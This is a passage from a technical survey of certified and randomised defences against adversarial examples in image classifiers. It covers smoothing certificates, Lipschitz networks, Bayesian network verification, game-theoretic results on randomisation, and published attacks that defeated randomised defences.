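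The mode rule is usually evaluated by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it certifies a radius of at least r. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, where a prediction is correct if it matches the label of the original input. A certificate alone guarantees only that a prediction is stable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity to their input. Correctness is checked against the test set's labels.

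Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results are a useful baseline. The last column adds the largest radius that 100,000 runs can certify at each noise level.

| ℓ₂ radius | Noise σ listed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 1.91 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.91 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 3.81 |

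The third row cannot be right as printed, since σ = 0.5 does not allow a radius of 2.0. The entry probably belongs to σ = 1. The 49% comes from only 500 ImageNet images, so it has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Since then, much of the progress has come from better base classifiers. Diffusion denoised smoothing adds the noise, removes most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and passes the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The certificate needs no change, because the formula for R holds for any h, including one that contains a denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that errors in the denoiser's noise estimate produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand this shift raised certified accuracy, and the paper claims the best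 ℓ₂ results so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In the table, low noise certifies more images at small radii but none at large ones. No single σ suits every radius, so another line of work varies it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ depend on the input and reports strong results across radii on both data sets, which no single noise level can match. The formula for R compares the same noise centred at two points, so a method that varies σ must also prevent the attacker from changing it. On ImageNet, the paper's denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier 305 million, and certifying an image takes 10,000 runs.

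The main alternative, a Lipschitz-bounded network, uses no random noise. It computes a score for each label and limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify an ℓ₂ change, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. This resembles mode preservation, with scores in place of probabilities. The divisor contains √2 instead of 2 because the ℓ₂ limit applies to all the scores together, so the top score cannot fall by the full amount while the second score rises by the full amount. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

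Such a certificate takes one run and has no probability of failure. Brau and colleagues regard the computation smoothing requires and its merely probabilistic guarantees as strong obstacles to using it. Lipschitz-bounded networks have been difficult to scale, and most had at most 32 million parameters and performed poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters. They report the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet at radius 1, an improvement of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. The ImageNet comparison is with other deterministic certificates, so it does not establish that these networks now outperform smoothing there.

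## What a bound on output distributions does not show

The divergence bound does not depend on the correct label or on how the classifier produces its answers. A small ε therefore guarantees less than the word "robust" suggests.

### Correctness

A classifier that guesses uniformly among K labels meets the bound with ε = 0 but is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. Pinot and colleagues call such a classifier "very robust but also completely inaccurate". A classifier that answers "cat" for every image also meets the bound with ε = 0. Its outputs have zero entropy, so it is a counterexample to their further claim that ε tends to infinity as the entropy of the outputs tends to 0.

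The problem also affects classifiers that use their input. If a ten-label classifier is right 90% of the time, replacing each of its answers with the next label on the list gives a classifier that is right at most 10% of the time. Every total variation distance and Rényi divergence between output distributions stays the same, because renaming the labels only reorders the terms in the sums.

The best reply is that ε was meant to be used with accuracy. Pinot and colleagues wanted a property that a provider can check before deployment, without access to the true distribution of inputs and labels. The provider can subtract ε from the measured accuracy, as in the CIFAR table. For the guesser with ten labels, this gives a guaranteed accuracy of 0.1, which is exactly right. With Gaussian noise of σ = r, the tolerance ε is 0.383, so a ten-label classifier needs a clean accuracy above 0.483 to guarantee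 better accuracy than guessing.

This answers the objection as long as both numbers apply to the same inputs. The tolerance holds at every possible input, but the accuracy is an average over the test set. Suppose a classifier with ε = 0.383 has an accuracy of 0.82 on test photographs but only 0.50 on photographs from a different camera. An attack can still lower the accuracy by at most 0.383, but the guaranteed accuracy falls from 0.44 to 0.12. The average can also be high when the classifier is always wrong on one class. And since the test labels belong to the original images, the measured accuracy doesn't show whether a perturbation within the budget can change an image's true class.

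### Individual models

Suppose a fair coin selects one of two models. The first outputs A at x and B at x′, and the second does the reverse. The output distribution is (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs, so every divergence between the two distributions is 0. But moving from x to x′ changes the output of whichever model the coin selects.

Whether this is a weakness depends on when the attacker acts. If A is the correct label at both inputs, an attacker who must choose between x and x′ before the coin toss causes an error half the time, whichever they choose. An attacker who sees the result of the toss first can cause an error every time by submitting x′ to the first model and x to the second.

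In a formula, the difference is the position of the supremum. Write h_ω for the deterministic classifier that results from the random draw ω, and 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Then

attack before the draw: E_x[ sup E_ω[ 1{h_ω(x + τ) ≠ c(x)} ] ],

attack after the draw: E_x[ E_ω[ sup 1{h_ω(x + τ) ≠ c(x)} ] ],

with both suprema over all τ such that ‖τ‖ ≤ r. The first is the adversarial risk R_adv that Pinot and colleagues use. The second is never smaller, because the attacker can fit τ to each ω.

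The gap can be almost as large as possible. Suppose a system picks one of 100 networks at random. All of them answer correctly at x, but each is wrong at one point within the budget, and no two are wrong at the same point. An attacker who chooses the input before the draw can raise the error only from 0 to 0.01, while one who knows which network was drawn always succeeds.

| System (correct label A) | Divergence (total variation) | Worst error, attack before the draw | Worst error, attack after the draw | Models that keep their answer |
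|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin picks one of two models with opposite answers | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| Coin picks "always A" or "always B" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all |
| 100 networks, each wrong at a different point | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | none |

The systems in the top two rows have the same output distribution at both inputs, but their risks after the draw are 1 and 0.5. So no calculation based on m(x) alone, whichever divergence it uses, can determine the risk from an attacker who sees the draw.

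The order makes no difference if the same perturbation is worst for every draw. With the gentle ramp, for example, the attacker always does best by going as far as possible towards the other class, so the risk is 7.2% whether or not the attacker sees where the noise has put the threshold.

A system can avoid the problem in the two-model example by making a fresh, unpredictable draw after each input arrives, which denies the attacker this knowledge. R_adv is then the right measure, even if every individual model is fragile. However, not every system that uses randomness meets this condition. A server that draws one network at start-up and uses it for every query is deterministic from then on, as is a majority vote over random values that the designer fixed in advance, so the divergence bound gives no guarantee for either.

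### Requiring most drawn models to be stable

Research on Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights from a posterior distribution, often uses a definition that covers the attacker who sees the drawn weights. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) considers the probability, over the draw of the weights, that some input in a set T around x gets a different answer from x. "Different" means either that the network's vector of label scores moves by more than a threshold δ or, in a second version, that the label changes. Both versions let the perturbation depend on the drawn network.

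The two versions give different results for an undecided network. If the scores are (0.5, 0.5) throughout T, the network is perfectly robust by the first version. The second version also draws a label from the scores, and Cardelli and colleagues point out that it gives a low probability of safety wherever the scores are similar. Like the test of equal labels, it counts some of the spread in the answers as fragility.

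Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the complementary probability:

P_safe = P_ω[ h_ω(x′) is in S for every x′ in T ],

where S is the set of acceptable outputs. They note that P_safe is at most the lowest probability of an acceptable output at any single input in T. This is the inequality between the two attack orders again, in terms of success instead of error. For the 100 networks, with S containing only the correct label, the lowest probability at a single input is 0.99 and P_safe is 0.

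Stability of the drawn models implies a total variation bound. If at least a share 1 − η of the draws each keep one label throughout the ball of radius r around x, the total variation distance between the output distributions at x and any x′ in the ball is at most η, because the distance cannot exceed the share of draws whose label changes. The two-model example shows that the converse is false. Stability does not guarantee a finite Rényi bound, because the unstable draws may produce a label at x′ that never occurs at x.

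P_safe can greatly understate the robustness of a system that makes a fresh draw for each query. Suppose the system adds Gaussian noise with σ = 4r to each image, and the classifier's boundary passes within r of almost every noisy image. Then nearly every draw is unstable and P_safe is close to 0, but the total variation distance between the output distributions is still at most 0.1.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two properties. Probabilistic robustness is P_safe. Decision robustness requires only that the network's final decision, the label with the highest average score over all draws, stays acceptable for every input in T. The 100 networks have decision robustness, since at least 99 of them are correct on any given input in T, but their probabilistic robustness is 0.

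A high P_safe can guarantee decision robustness. If 90% of the draws give the correct label a score above 0.6 at every input in T, and scores cannot be negative, the label's average score is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. No other label can then have a higher average.

Cardelli and colleagues measured the share of stable draws for three ways of approximating the posterior, which had similar accuracy. They trained a network with 512 hidden units to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and perturbed one small feature of each image because their exact verification method could not handle more. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, the share fell gradually as the allowed perturbation grew. With Monte Carlo dropout, it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, so nearly all the drawn networks failed at about the same perturbation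 size. Randomness in the weights may thus add little variety to how the drawn networks respond to an attack.

### Repeated draws

Suppose the error probability is 0.02 at the original input and 0.10 at the perturbed one. The attack then adds 0.08 to the probability of an error in a single draw. Over ten independent draws, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18 without the attack and 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.65 with it, so the attack adds 0.47. The increase over repeated draws matters wherever one wrong label is enough to cause harm, for example when the label unlocks a door.

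A total variation bound for one draw gives a weaker bound for n draws. Pair each draw at x with a draw at x′ so that the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε. All n pairs agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the distance between the two sequences of answers is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

With ε = 0.08 and n = 10, the left-hand side is 0.57. The actual distance in the example is 0.47, if there are only two labels.

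Rényi divergence has a simpler rule. For independent draws, the sum in its definition splits into n equal factors, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

D_β(n draws) = n · D_β(one draw).

In the example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clean distribution to the attacked one is 0.051 for one draw and 0.51 for ten. The formula of Pinot and colleagues converts these to total variation values of 0.16 and 0.49. The value for one draw is twice the true distance of 0.08, but the value for ten is closer to the true distance than the 0.57 from the pairing argument.

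The advantage grows with the number of draws. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate the exact limit by treating the n noisy images as one long vector. The perturbation appears n times in this vector, so its ℓ₂ size is √n · r, and the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(√n · r/(2σ)) − 1. The table uses σ = 4r.

| Draws | From n total variation bounds | Converted from Kullback-Leibler | Exact Gaussian limit |
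|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.649 | 0.389 | 0.307 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.789 |

To keep the tolerance at 0.1 over ten draws, a designer needs √10 times as much noise, or a standard deviation of about 12.6r.

High-order Rényi bounds are also better when errors are rare. Suppose the error probability at x is 0.001. A total variation tolerance of 0.08 allows it to rise to 0.081. At that rate, 100 draws would almost certainly include an error. If the maximum log ratio is at most 0.1, the error probability can rise only to 0.0011. The chance of at least one error in 100 draws is then at most 0.105, compared with 0.095 without an attack.

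Both rules still hold as upper bounds if the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing the earlier answers. Whatever those answers were, the next output distribution is within ε of m(x), so the same calculation applies at each step. Similar results are standard in differential privacy, where an analyst may query one database several times.

The step-by-step version also applies to a language model that samples its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that, given the same preceding output, a small change to the prompt moves the distribution of the next token by at most 0.001 in total variation. Over 500 tokens, or about a page of text, the distance between the distributions of whole answers can reach 0.39.

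Repetition can also help the defender. With two labels, if the system makes nine draws and reports the majority label, an error rate of 0.10 per draw becomes about 0.0009 for the vote. The designer can use such votes instead of single draws, or limit how many times a user may try.

### Testing the bound

An outside tester sees labels, not probabilities. For one probability at one input, Cardelli and colleagues use a standard formula: the estimate is within θ of the true value, except with probability α, if the number of draws n satisfies

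n > log(2/α) / 2θ².

This takes 292 draws with θ = α = 0.075, as in their experiments, and about 38,000 with θ = 0.01 and α = 0.001. Fewer draws are enough when the probability is near 0 or 1. If it is known to be above 0.9, a tighter formula reduces the 292 to at most 181. Each draw in their work is a whole network that they must then verify or attack, and testing one image took 120 seconds on average.

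Estimating a total variation distance takes more runs, because the errors in all K probabilities add up. With n runs at an input, the estimated probability of label k has a standard deviation of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n). Half the sum of these standard deviations is at most ½√((K − 1)/n), so the estimated distribution is on average no further than this from the true one. With n runs at each of two inputs, the estimated distance between their output distributions is then off by at most √((K − 1)/n) on average.

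A tester needs 90,000 runs at each input to bring this limit down to 0.01 for ten labels, and about 10 million for 1,000 labels. With too few runs, the estimated distance is usually too high. For a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten labels, the true distance between the output distributions at two inputs is 0, but 1,000 runs at each input give an estimate of about 0.05.

If a label has never appeared in the runs at x, the runs give no finite upper limit on the Rényi divergence, because the label's probability at x could be zero.

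Showing that a classifier violates the bound takes less computation than showing that it satisfies it. If the probability of one label, chosen in advance, changes by 0.2 between two inputs, about 450 runs on each input are enough to reject a tolerance of 0.1 by three standard errors. But a test that finds no violation covers only the pairs of inputs tested.

Those pairs are a tiny fraction of what an attacker can use. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, moving each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by the full ℓ∞ budget already gives 2^3072, or about 10^925, options. Choosing perturbations at random does not help much. If a flat boundary lies at distance r/2 from the image, where r is the ℓ₂ budget, an attacker can cross it with a step of half the budget, but a uniformly random point in the ball of radius r lies beyond it with probability below 10^(−190).

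One reason Cardelli and colleagues give for not judging safety from a distribution over inputs is that adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space. Wang and colleagues, who study random perturbations rather than attackers, find that estimating a very small error probability at a single input usually takes special rare-event methods. Estimating the average over a large data set is much easier and often takes only one random perturbation per image, because a small number of fragile images account for most of the error.

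*BaB-prob* (2025), a verifier for the random case, checks whether a network keeps a required margin at a correctly classified input with at least a given probability when Gaussian noise is added. It estimates the probabilities by sampling, and its final decision has a statistical confidence guarantee. A positive result covers the noisy classifier's reliability only at that input, not at the inputs around it.

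A designer who adds Gaussian noise to the input can calculate ε from the formula instead of measuring it, which leaves only accuracy to estimate. This is the best reply to the testing problem, but it requires trusting that the system adds fresh noise each time.

### Proofs for networks without a noise formula

Bayesian networks have no such formula for ε, but bound propagation can cover all inputs in a region at once. Wicker and colleagues (2020) replace each pixel with the interval of values the attacker can reach, and each weight with an interval around a sampled value. They then calculate, layer by layer, an interval that must contain every possible result. If all the outputs in the final interval are acceptable, every network in that box of weights is safe for every input in T. Adding up the posterior probabilities of separate safe boxes gives a lower bound on P_safe.

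The bound can be very low because a box in many dimensions contains little probability. If 1,000 weights are independent and Gaussian, a box extending three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean has probability 0.067. At two standard deviations, the probability is about 6 × 10^(−21).

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore enlarge each box step by step until the safety proof fails. A second version uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that do not threaten safety. They report bounds up to 40% tighter than the earlier method's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Computing an exact answer remains infeasible for networks of even moderate size, because deciding whether a single drawn network is safe is already NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

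In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the approach to average scores, with bounds that hold with certainty. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign and a network that separates speed limits from warning signs, they proved that the average score of the correct class is at least 0.81 for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. If the system draws its label from the average scores, it errs with probability at most 0.19 on each of these images. The probability of the correct label lies between 0.81 and 1 for all of them, so the total variation distance between the label distributions of any two is also at most 0.19.

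The calculation finds the lowest score for each box of weights and then averages over the boxes, so the figure of 0.81 also holds against an attacker who sees the drawn weights but not the final draw of the label. However, the method can badly underestimate the robustness of a system whose models fail at different points. If each of the 100 networks gave the correct label a score near 0 at a different point, the lower bound would be close to 0, even though the average score might never fall below 0.99.

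## Whether randomising beats the best deterministic classifier

Allowing randomised classifiers can reduce the lowest achievable adversarial risk by almost 50 percentage points when there are three or more labels. With two labels and no restriction on the deterministic classifiers, it makes no difference. It can never raise the lowest achievable risk, because every deterministic classifier is also a randomised one. These results assume the sampling rule and an attacker who knows the classifier but acts before the random draw. Each answer is compared with the correct label of the original input.

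### Defence as a game

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence in binary classification as a zero-sum game. The defender first chooses a classifier. The attacker, who knows the classifier and the data distribution, then moves each input by at most the budget r. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong.

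A pure Nash equilibrium is a classifier and an attack where neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. One can exist if the attacker isn't penalised for moving inputs. For example, if two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line, the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, and the original boundary is still the best one for the shifted inputs.

Pinot and colleagues find this attacker unrealistic and subtract a penalty from the payoff. The penalty is a weight λ, between 0 and 1, times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved. They prove that no pure equilibrium then exists and that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers outperforms it.

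In the one-dimensional example, the true boundary is at 0.5 and r = 0.02. If the penalty is 0.1 times the share of inputs moved, an attacker facing the sharp threshold at 0.5 moves the nearest 4% of inputs across it, for a payoff of 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6%.

After this attack, the correct label is B for every input between 0.48 and 0.5, and A for every input between 0.5 and 0.52. The defender would prefer a classifier that swaps its answers in these two strips. But against the swapped classifier, the attacker would leave the original inputs in the strips unchanged, because the classifier already gets them wrong.

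Suppose the defender instead uses the threshold with probability 0.9 and the swapped classifier with probability 0.1. Moving an input across the boundary now succeeds only 90% of the time, so the payoff falls to 0.04 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2%. The attacker could also move inputs from just outside the strips into them, where the swapped classifier errs, but the 10% chance of an error equals the penalty, so the attacker gains nothing.

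No deterministic classifier can keep the payoff below 3.6%, because for each input x between 0.46 and 0.5, the attacker can move both x and x + 0.04 to x + 0.02. Any label the classifier gives there is wrong for one of the two inputs.

The advantage depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker also moves the inputs that lie just outside the strips, and the mixture's adversarial risk is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 4%, the same as the sharp threshold's.

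### Two classifiers with different weak points

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues drop the penalty in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* and let both players randomise. In their example, half of the inputs are at 0 and labelled −1, while a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labelled +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. Classifier f₁ outputs +1 only for inputs below −½, and f₂ outputs +1 only for inputs above ½.

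| Input | Correct label | Share of inputs | Worst error of f₁ | Worst error of f₂ | Worst error, f₁ or f₂ at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| −1 | +1 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial risk | | | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

The attacker can fool f₁ by moving the input from 0 to −1, or f₂ by moving it to 1, but no single move fools both. Mixing doesn't help on the outer inputs, because the attacker can move them to 0, where both classifiers output −1.

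Randomising helps the attacker only if the defender can respond to the attack. If the attacker always moved 0 to 1, the defender could switch to f₁ and cut the risk to ½. If the attacker picks the direction by a fair coin toss, the risk is ¾ for f₁, f₂ and every mixture of the two.

Meunier and colleagues prove that this balance holds in general. When both players may randomise, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee by committing first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by committing first. They assume a bounded loss and a continuity condition that neural networks with continuous activation functions satisfy. A best mixture may not exist, but mixtures can get as close to the optimal risk as desired.

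In 2023, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gave an exact formula for the benefit of mixing. At each input, take the share of the drawn classifiers that the attacker could fool separately, and subtract the largest share that one perturbation can fool at once. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's choice. Then

R_adv(mixture) = average R_adv of the classifiers in it − average matching penny gap over the inputs.

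In the example, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½ at 0 and zero at the outer inputs. It averages ¼, so the risk is 1 − ¼ = ¾. For two equally likely classifiers, the gap is ½ wherever the attacker can fool each of them but not both at once. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) derives a formula for such pairs that agrees with this.

A mixture is therefore never worse than its worst member, but it beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and their lowest risk. If the same perturbation is always worst for all the classifiers, the gap is zero and mixing cannot beat the best one. The gentle ramp is an example. Its adversarial risk of 7.2% is exactly the average risk of the sharp thresholds it mixes, while the threshold at 0.5 alone has a risk of 4%.

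### With two labels, some threshold does at least as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for any randomised classifier m with two labels, 0 and 1, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. Let g(x) be the probability that m outputs 1 on input x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that outputs 1 if g(x) > t and 0 otherwise.

If the correct label of an input x is 0, the error of m at a perturbed input x′ is g(x′), so the attacker can raise the error to s, the supremum of g within the budget. The attacker can make h_t wrong exactly when s > t. As with the thresholded error regions, this holds for a share s of the levels t, so the average worst-case loss of the classifiers h_t at x equals the worst-case loss of m.

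If the correct label is 1, let i be the infimum of g within the budget. The worst error of m is 1 − i. The attacker can make h_t wrong whenever t > i and cannot do so when t < i. The case t = i depends on whether g reaches its infimum, but a single level does not affect the average over t, which is 1 − i. Averaging over all inputs and their labels gives

R_adv(m) = ∫₀¹ R_adv(h_t) dt.

The risks of the h_t cannot all be above their average, so at least one h_t has a risk no higher than that of m. The published theorem gives only an inequality for some functions g, but the argument above shows that the equality holds whenever the integrals are well defined.

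We can also see the result by drawing t uniformly at random and reporting h_t(x). This gives label 1 with probability g(x), so the output distribution matches that of m at every input. Raising t can only change labels from 1 to 0, so a perturbation that makes h_t err at one value of t also makes it err at every value where the original label is easier to change. The new mixture has no matching penny gap, and its risk is the average of its members' risks.

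In the example by Meunier and colleagues, the mixture answers +1 with probability ½ outside the interval from −½ to ½, and always answers −1 inside it. For t below ½, h_t answers +1 outside the interval and has an adversarial risk of 1. For t of ½ or more, h_t always answers −1 and has a risk of ½. The average over t is ¾, as the theorem requires, so the constant classifier, with a risk of ½, beats the mixture.

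The best level need not be ½, which corresponds to the mode rule. In the earlier example where an attack lowers the correct label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 at every input, the mode rule has an adversarial risk of 1. If the two labels are equally common, a level below 0.49 makes h_t output 1 at every input, so its risk is 0.5, slightly less than the sampling rule's 0.51.

For a randomised ensemble, h_t is a weighted vote that outputs 1 when the models voting for 1 have a total weight above t. With 100 equally weighted models, there are only 100 such rules to compare. For a classifier with noise on its input, h_t is randomised smoothing with the threshold ½ replaced by t.

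The deterministic classifier can require much more computation. Sampling from an ensemble runs one model per query, whereas the vote runs all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag give limited computing power as a reason for interest in randomised ensembles. With Gaussian noise, the system has to estimate g from many runs.

### Why a mixture can still win

The classifier h_t in the threshold theorem may not belong to the set of classifiers from which the designer built m. In the example with f₁ and f₂, "always −1" beats the mixture but is neither f₁ nor f₂. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example with four inputs in which no linear classifier has an adversarial risk below ⅓, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of ¼. Thresholding this mixture gives the rules "answer 1 if either classifier does" and "answer 1 only if both do". One of these rules has a risk of at most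 ¼, so it cannot be linear.

In their most extreme example, the only input is at 0, and every available classifier is linear with a boundary at distance r. Each classifier errs on only one perturbation within the budget, in a different direction for each. Every deterministic choice therefore has a risk of 1, but a mixture spread evenly over all directions has a risk of 0, because any one perturbation fools a negligible share of the classifiers. A constant classifier with the correct label would also have a risk of 0, but it is not among the available classifiers.

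Whether mixing can help depends on which deterministic classifiers are allowed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomised ensembles offer no advantage if, for any two classifiers in the allowed set, the set also contains the one that predicts positive when either does and the one that predicts positive when both do. The set of all measurable functions meets this condition, but the set of linear classifiers does not. A designer limited to networks of a fixed size may therefore gain from mixing, even though a larger deterministic classifier would do at least as well.

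The 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues has a different explanation, because its setting penalises the attacker for moving inputs. In the example with λ = 0.1, a 10% chance of an error only just offsets the penalty for moving an input. If thresholded classifiers replace the mixture, the same move makes an error certain at a tenth of the threshold levels t, giving a payoff of 0.9 after the penalty. The average payoff over t is then higher than the mixture's payoff, so the equality in the proof fails.

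### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, a single probability no longer describes m(x), and the threshold argument fails. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness can then help even when the designer can choose any deterministic classifier.

Their simplest example has five equally likely inputs arranged in a ring, each with a different correct label. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a common point, but no other pair. A deterministic classifier gives only one label at that point, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, so its adversarial risk is at least ⅗.

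A randomised classifier can choose between two neighbouring inputs' labels with equal probability at any point the attacker can reach from both, and give the only possible label elsewhere. The attacker can then raise the error at each input to ½ but no further, so the risk is ½. No classifier can have a lower risk, because the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer for each neighbouring pair add up to at most 1. Adding these inequalities for all five pairs counts every input twice, so the five probabilities add up to at most 2.5, an average of at most ½.

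The advantage grows with the number of labels if every pair of inputs shares a reachable point but no three do. A deterministic classifier can then protect only one of K inputs, while the randomised classifier still has a risk of ½.

| Inputs, each with its own label | Best deterministic risk | Best randomised risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
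| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Such inputs exist in K dimensions with an ℓ₂ budget of 1/√2, for example when input k has 1 as its k-th coordinate and 0 as every other coordinate. Any two inputs are then √2 apart, so the attacker can move both to their midpoint but cannot move any third input there. Earlier work had found the three-input case.

For any finite set of labelled inputs, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues draw a graph that links two inputs if their labels differ and they are at most 2r apart. They prove that randomising helps, for some choice of the inputs' probabilities, exactly when the set has at least one of these features:

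- a group of inputs that are all linked to each other but have no reachable point common to all of them;
- an odd ring of five or more inputs with no links except those between neighbours, or the pattern obtained from such a ring by swapping linked and unlinked pairs.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker's reachable regions are boxes, and if every pair of boxes overlaps, they all share a common point. This rules out the table's construction, but rings still work. The 2025 paper uses larger triangle-free graphs to construct distributions where the difference is arbitrarily close to ½ for the ℓ∞ norm too. Several inputs can share a label in these distributions.

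Linear programming can find the lowest randomised risk once all the groups of inputs with a common reachable point are known. But deciding whether the advantage over deterministic classifiers reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm decides this efficiently in every case.

A randomised classifier can therefore beat the best deterministic one on some multiclass problems, but these constructions do not show that it does so for photographs. If inputs with different labels are always more than 2r apart, some deterministic classifier already has zero adversarial risk on them. The proofs also cover only distributions with finitely many inputs, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues leave the question open for more general ones.

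### Tests of randomised defences

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early practical defence that resizes each image at random and pads it with zeros at random positions before classifying it. For a network with 299 × 299 inputs, Xie and colleagues enlarged the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it to 331, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack, which averaged over a small set of these combinations, left an accuracy of 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible.

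In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) bypassed the defence with Expectation Over Transformation, which averages the gradient over fresh random draws. They found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its small set of combinations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded from their own attacks that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defence.

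Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attacks need to average over random draws. They repeated published attacks on five randomised defences using one random draw per step, usually with smaller steps and sometimes with more steps. The original attacks had succeeded on 100% of images, and the versions without averaging succeeded on 96.1% to 100%. For random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original evaluation.

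Gao and colleagues also tested random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attack with fifty steps and one random draw per step fooled the network on every image, and so did an attack with ten steps and five draws per step. They explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness as it proceeds.

More randomness can make attacks harder. A defence with 25 kinds of transformation, each with random settings, withstood attack for three years. But the network then has to learn to classify the transformed images, and Gao and colleagues find that this training reduces the protection. They prove this for two classes on a line, with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 centred at −1 and 1. In this example, the defence shifts the inputs by adding noise with mean 1, and training moves the boundary to correct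 for the shift. The table applies their formulas to noise of variance 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, boundary at 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, boundary still at 0 | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, boundary moved to 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many noisy runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

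Noise lowers the accuracy under attack because the classifier gets fewer answers right to begin with. It appears to help in the last column, the share of correct answers that survive the attack, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. The undefended classifier has the highest accuracy under attack, which is consistent with the threshold theorem for two labels. In slides on the paper, Gao adds that randomised defences still hinder black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's internals.

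Experiments with randomised ensembles looked more promising at first. Pinot and colleagues trained a second network in one boosting step and drew one of the two networks at random for each query. In 2020 they reported a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 0.55 under an adaptive version of PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. The figures were 0.53 and 0.35 under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Dbouk and Shanbhag challenged such results in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They showed that adaptive PGD can fail to find effective perturbations against an ensemble, and designed an attack called ARC for this setting. They found randomised ensembles more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks across several architectures, data sets and norms. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, this work showed that the training methods of both game-theoretic papers were inadequate.

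The example with f₁ and f₂ shows how gradient attacks can fail. Meunier and colleagues define the two classifiers by the scores −x − ½ and x − ½, and each outputs +1 when its score is positive. The average score is −½ at every x, so its gradient is zero. An attack that follows this gradient starts at x = 0, never moves and finds no error, although a step of 1 in either direction would make one of the two classifiers err.

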